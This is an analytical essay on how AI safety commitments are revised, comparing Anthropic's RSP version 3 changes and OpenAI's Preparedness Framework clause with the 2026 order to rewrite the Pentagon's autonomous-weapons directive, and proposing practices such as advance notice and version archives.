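Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy's own change log, which Anthropic includes at the end of the document, makes it possible to compare the main clauses with those of the previous versions:

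| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and release | Neither may go ahead without adequate safeguards | Anthropic must delay in two situations, and otherwise explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| Safeguards for future models | A required standard for each capability threshold | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
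| Testing and reporting | Full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A public risk report every three to six months, including test results |
| Plans | Non-binding descriptions of planned safeguards | A public roadmap of goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert input into assessments | Public outside review, compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information |

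Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every developer does, so if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid for models whose abilities nobody could predict in detail.

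The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do alongside what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. It promises that Anthropic itself will pursue ambitious research projects on security, keep thorough records of its internal AI development and systematically check how its models behave. Other companies could usefully copy this layout, because it lets readers see a gap between plans and recommendations that is hidden in most frameworks.

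Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Whether Anthropic then has to wait depends on its rivals:

| | All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | At least one does not, or Anthropic cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, and match any rival's safeguards | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
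| **Rivals are close behind or level** | Delay until its safeguards match theirs | No duty to delay |

A promise to delay would set Anthropic back most in the situation in the bottom right cell, which is also the most likely, since Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even then, if Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole poses a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must publish an analysis of the competition and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve.

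Conditional promises can spread a norm better than unconditional ones. If Anthropic will pause regardless of what its rivals do, a rival's caution doesn't lead to any extra restraint from Anthropic. Under version 3.0, a rival that adopts strong safeguards helps create the conditions in which Anthropic has to match them. But this works only if every serious competitor can show that it is careful and Anthropic can verify it. If each of five competitors has an independent 80 percent chance of showing this, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent.

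*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, welcomes the roadmaps and risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Mowshowitz similarly objects that nobody else has reason to make a commitment Anthropic has found too hard. On balance, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. That preference is reasonable for Anthropic's own credibility, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wanted the original promise to become a norm, because an honest withdrawal can convince rivals that the commitment is unrealistic just as well as a broken promise can.

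In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, Anthropic mostly disputed how the norm applies. It still held that dangerous models need strong safeguards, and rejected only the idea that a company must provide them regardless of what its rivals do. Later companies and lawmakers can therefore still quote that standard.

Anthropic amended the new version three times by the end of May. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, readers had pointed out that "compress two years" of progress could refer to researchers' productivity or to AI's abilities. Version 3.1, on 2 April, specified the second meaning and made clear that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as it did in November when it postponed a training run. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological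 weapons "to better track the threat model". Readers can't tell from that description whether the threshold went up or down.

The amendment on reviewers strengthened the policy, because version 3.0 required Anthropic only to consult the Trust when choosing them. The freedom to pause adds no duty that a rival could copy.

### OpenAI's clause and the response of other companies

OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. A clause added to its Preparedness Framework lets it reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

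Suppose that safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, that OpenAI requires 8, and that a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 4 but not to 3. If the rival then fell to 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. The clause therefore keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's but doesn't ensure that they are adequate, although the condition about overall risk might stop OpenAI from going that low. The clause's trigger is narrower than Anthropic's because a rival must already have released a dangerous model. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in anticipation of such a release.

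OpenAI cannot have been following version 3. Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI either, because Anthropic's earlier policies had already warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR had suggested such an exception in September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy took effect and before OpenAI had a framework. Both companies also faced the same competition, which could have led them to similar policies without either copying the other.

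The evidence on what other companies did after February 2026 is thin. By June, the Future of Life Institute counted Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies that had weakened their promises. That count does not show that Google DeepMind or Meta did so because of Anthropic, and OpenAI had weakened its promises before Anthropic did. In the autumn, several companies strengthened their commitments to outside scrutiny. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators, and six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Neither step restored a duty to stop. So far, the norm seems to have become weaker on pausing and stronger on outside scrutiny, but there is little proof that Anthropic's rewrite caused either change.

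Law limits how far these companies can retreat from their published practices. A large developer in California can rewrite its safety framework but must still have one. The European code, which Anthropic signed, requires a company that finds a model's risk unacceptable to act before going ahead, whatever its rivals are doing. This preserves part of the commitment that Anthropic dropped in version 3 of its policy.

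Anthropic also decided to use separate documents to meet legal duties that go beyond the RSP or differ from it. This keeps the RSP short and lets the company experiment with it. It may also mean that breaking a promise in the RSP does not breach the framework that California enforces. Readers now have to compare the RSP with that framework to learn which promises carry a penalty.

### The order to rewrite the directive

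In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and required a review every year afterwards. The memorandum attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous oversight and for AI that is reliable and controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A classified annex was also due by 3 September.

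None of this specifies which parts of the directive the Pentagon should change. An official could cite the memorandum to justify abolishing the senior review as an unnecessary barrier, or adding tests as a way to ensure control. The memorandum also contains no instruction to publish the result. Its language comes closer than Anthropic's to disputing the norm itself, because a government that calls safeguards bureaucracy gives others a reason to think they were never needed.

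CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the yearly review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. But the Pentagon already had a ten-year limit, so the yearly review changes only the pace. A foreign ministry that based its own policy on the directive might have to consider ten new versions in a decade instead of the one it once expected.

The earlier revisions were quieter. In 2017 the Department of Defense changed only titles and references in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the revised directive included a one-sentence summary of those changes. In January 2023, Horowitz called the new text "not a major policy change" and said it was partly meant to make the language clear to people inside and outside the Pentagon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

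### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

- How would the new directive prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from causing attacks on American troops?
- Had the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries might use accidents to turn allies against American bases and flights?
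- How was it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into hitting the wrong target?
- What protected civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Had allies been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and how often?
- Who was responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and did the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group have staff for it?

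The questions about allies concern the directive's standing abroad. A host government might accept American autonomous weapons partly because it can read the rules for testing them. If an accident followed a secret or weaker revision, that government could restrict access to its bases, and Gallego feared that an enemy might cause an accident to bring this about. But none of the six questions was about whether the Pentagon would publish the new text.

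Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week. A Pentagon official told the outlet that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is a common misreading of the directive. Horowitz was less worried than Gallego because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate's defence bill would do some of this.

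### Competing proposals for the new text

CSIS wants to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions in Ukraine, but CSIS argues that the decisive technology is the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones. Such software could soon select targets and order attacks without a person, while officials still think of an autonomous weapon as something that flies.

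Just Security recommends keeping the directive's structure and clarifying its terms. Its main example is a swarm of drones that a brigade sends against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm is semi-autonomous at launch because the operator selected a "specific target group", but it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If it may, a weapon that had not gone through senior review could choose its own targets. Just Security also recommends that the Pentagon decide where AI agents that plan operations and advise commanders belong.

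Both proposals treat software outside the weapon as a problem, but one of Just Security's examples shows a drawback of CSIS's solution. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but in practice an operator has to approve each attack. The military can currently treat such a drone as semi-autonomous because of how the drone is used. A definition based on what an agent is "capable of" might send the drone, and a great deal of command software, to the three senior officials.

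Those officials would struggle to keep up. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that militaries have good reason to retrain AI on fresh battlefield data, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Small changes in the data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, at each firm's discretion, so that review runs alongside development. This would speed up review whichever definition the Pentagon chose. It would also recreate a problem AI companies have with embedded evaluators, because an adviser who helped design a weapon may be reluctant to find fault with it.

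A new definition would also affect five US partners that put the 2023 wording into a joint draft for the UN talks. If the Pentagon adopted CSIS's version, they would have to choose between following the United States and keeping their own text. Clarifying what "specific target group" means would leave the shared wording unchanged.

### No public text after the deadline

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as a current requirement and linked to the 2023 text. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, so publicly available information doesn't show whether anything changed. An earlier defence act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of a change, so some legislators may know.

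Work on the weapons themselves has continued. The Pentagon aims to have a new command for drones and other autonomous systems working by October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Other governments can read about that timetable but cannot find out which rules the command's weapons will have to meet.

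A ministry can still use the 2023 directive as a template, copying its flowchart, approval stages and testing duties whether or not the Pentagon keeps them. But the directive was persuasive partly because the world's most powerful military said it operated that way. A minister who proposes a similar review can now say only that the Americans published one in 2023 and have been told to replace it. Opponents can reply that the United States found it too slow, and nobody can check that claim.

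A secret replacement would do more damage than a weak public one. Allies could criticise a public text, copy its better parts or announce that they were keeping the old rules. If the text were secret, they could not tell whether they still shared a practice with the United States. The American refusal to sign the 2026 REAIM document adds to that doubt.

### Evidence for changing, and the suspicion it creates

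The best argument for revising a safety practice is that people usually write the first version before they know much. In 2023 Anthropic treated an early ability to self-replicate as a reason for level 3 safeguards. A year later it concluded that the ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a "checkpoint" that triggers further investigation. It had also promised tests with a sixfold safety margin, but the science of testing could not reliably provide one. A company that kept such rules unchanged would spend effort on the wrong dangers. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy on military AI could be outdated within six months.

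A company learns most about a rule's faults when the rule starts to constrain it, which is also when it has most to gain from weakening the rule. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. That same month, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. The explanation is plausible, and a company that wanted to hide its failures would not have reported a three-day delay. But the extension can still look self-serving to outsiders because it followed a missed deadline.

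In May 2025, the same month it activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard. The standard no longer required it to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. It may have been right about the danger, but a company about to fail its own standard would have made the same change at the same time.

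If a publisher can change any promise when it becomes inconvenient, followers have little reason to rely on it. One useful test is whether the reason for a change would have been convincing before the rule became a burden. The discovery that nobody can measure a sixfold margin passes this test, because the requirement would have been flawed even if the company had easily met it. Rivals' failure to do the same passes only if the publisher had already said that its promise depended on them. Anthropic's warnings in earlier versions of its policy help its case, although many readers had taken the promise to be firmer than it was.

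### How to revise a practice well

Requiring advance notice makes it less tempting for a company to escape a rule by rewriting it. Suppose a model fails a safety test, the company needs 90 days to finish the safeguards, and each day of delay costs it $5 million. Keeping its promise would cost $450 million. If rewriting the policy would cost $100 million in lost goodwill and the new version could take effect at once, the company would save $350 million by rewriting it. If it had to announce the change 60 days ahead, it would also lose $300 million while it waited, so it would save only $50 million, and with 70 days' notice it would save nothing.

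The notice period should apply only to changes that weaken a rule, because a company that discovers a new danger needs to tighten its rules immediately. The notice requirement should also be in a document the company cannot easily change, or the company could remove it in its first revision. Anthropic's board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Requiring the Trust's consent to weaken a rule would be a stronger check. California could also require companies to publish a weaker framework 30 days before it takes effect, instead of allowing them up to 30 days after the change.

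The two publishers have followed good practice unevenly:

| Practice | RSP version 3.0 | The directive in 2023 | The directive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published on the day it took effect | Published on the day it took effect | Rewrite announced 90 days ahead, but no text |
| Marked-up text | None listed, unlike versions 3.1 to 3.3 | Scharre, an outside expert, made a comparison | Nothing to compare |
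| Reasons | Explained in the policy and an announcement | Explained in briefings, with gaps | Only the memorandum's general aims |
| Outside comment | Readers' comments led to version 3.1 | Campaigners questioned an official at a briefing | Letters and proposals from senators and think tanks |
| Old versions | All available on one page | 2012 text still available | 2023 text still available |

Marking up the text works for a few edits, as in version 3.3, but in a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where readers most need help finding the changes, almost every line would be marked. A table that lists each old promise and states whether the publisher has kept, changed or dropped it would be more useful. Anthropic came close to this in 2024, when the change log for version 2.0 described the most notable changes one by one and gave reasons for most of them. The log entry for version 3.0, the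 biggest change of all, consists of two sentences and a link.

A publisher should give a reason for each edit, because readers will otherwise supply their own. A one-line note about the Pentagon's style guide would have prevented the dispute with Human Rights Watch over "shall" and "will". A publisher that changes a number should also say whether the new one is stricter.

During a comment period, outside readers can find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The ambiguity in Anthropic's threshold for AI research lasted 37 days in a policy that was already in force, and readers noticed it without any special access. A defence ministry that could not invite public comment could still show a draft to allies who had adopted its wording, and they could warn it about clauses that would make its rules differ from theirs.

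An archive of past versions lets an outsider judge past conduct by the rules that applied at the time. It also protects followers, who can cite a dated version and decide whether to accept the next one. If a country wrote "as defined in the current US directive" into its law, the Pentagon could change that law, possibly in secret. The country could keep its definition fixed by writing "as defined in the directive of 25 January 2023" instead.

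Publishers can put the provisions they expect to change often in a separate document. Methods for testing a weapon's software may become outdated every six months, but the requirement that named officials approve the weapon twice does not. If the Pentagon kept the approvals in the directive and moved the methods to an annex, it could review the annex every year without unsettling everyone who had copied the rest. Anthropic can now similarly update its roadmap without amending the RSP, and it has said it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

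A publisher that withdraws a practice should announce the withdrawal, giving the date, the reason and the systems that the old rules still cover. Those who adopted the practice can then defend their own version on its merits. If the publisher simply stops mentioning the practice, they may keep citing it as an example and learn from a rival during a negotiation that the publisher has abandoned it.
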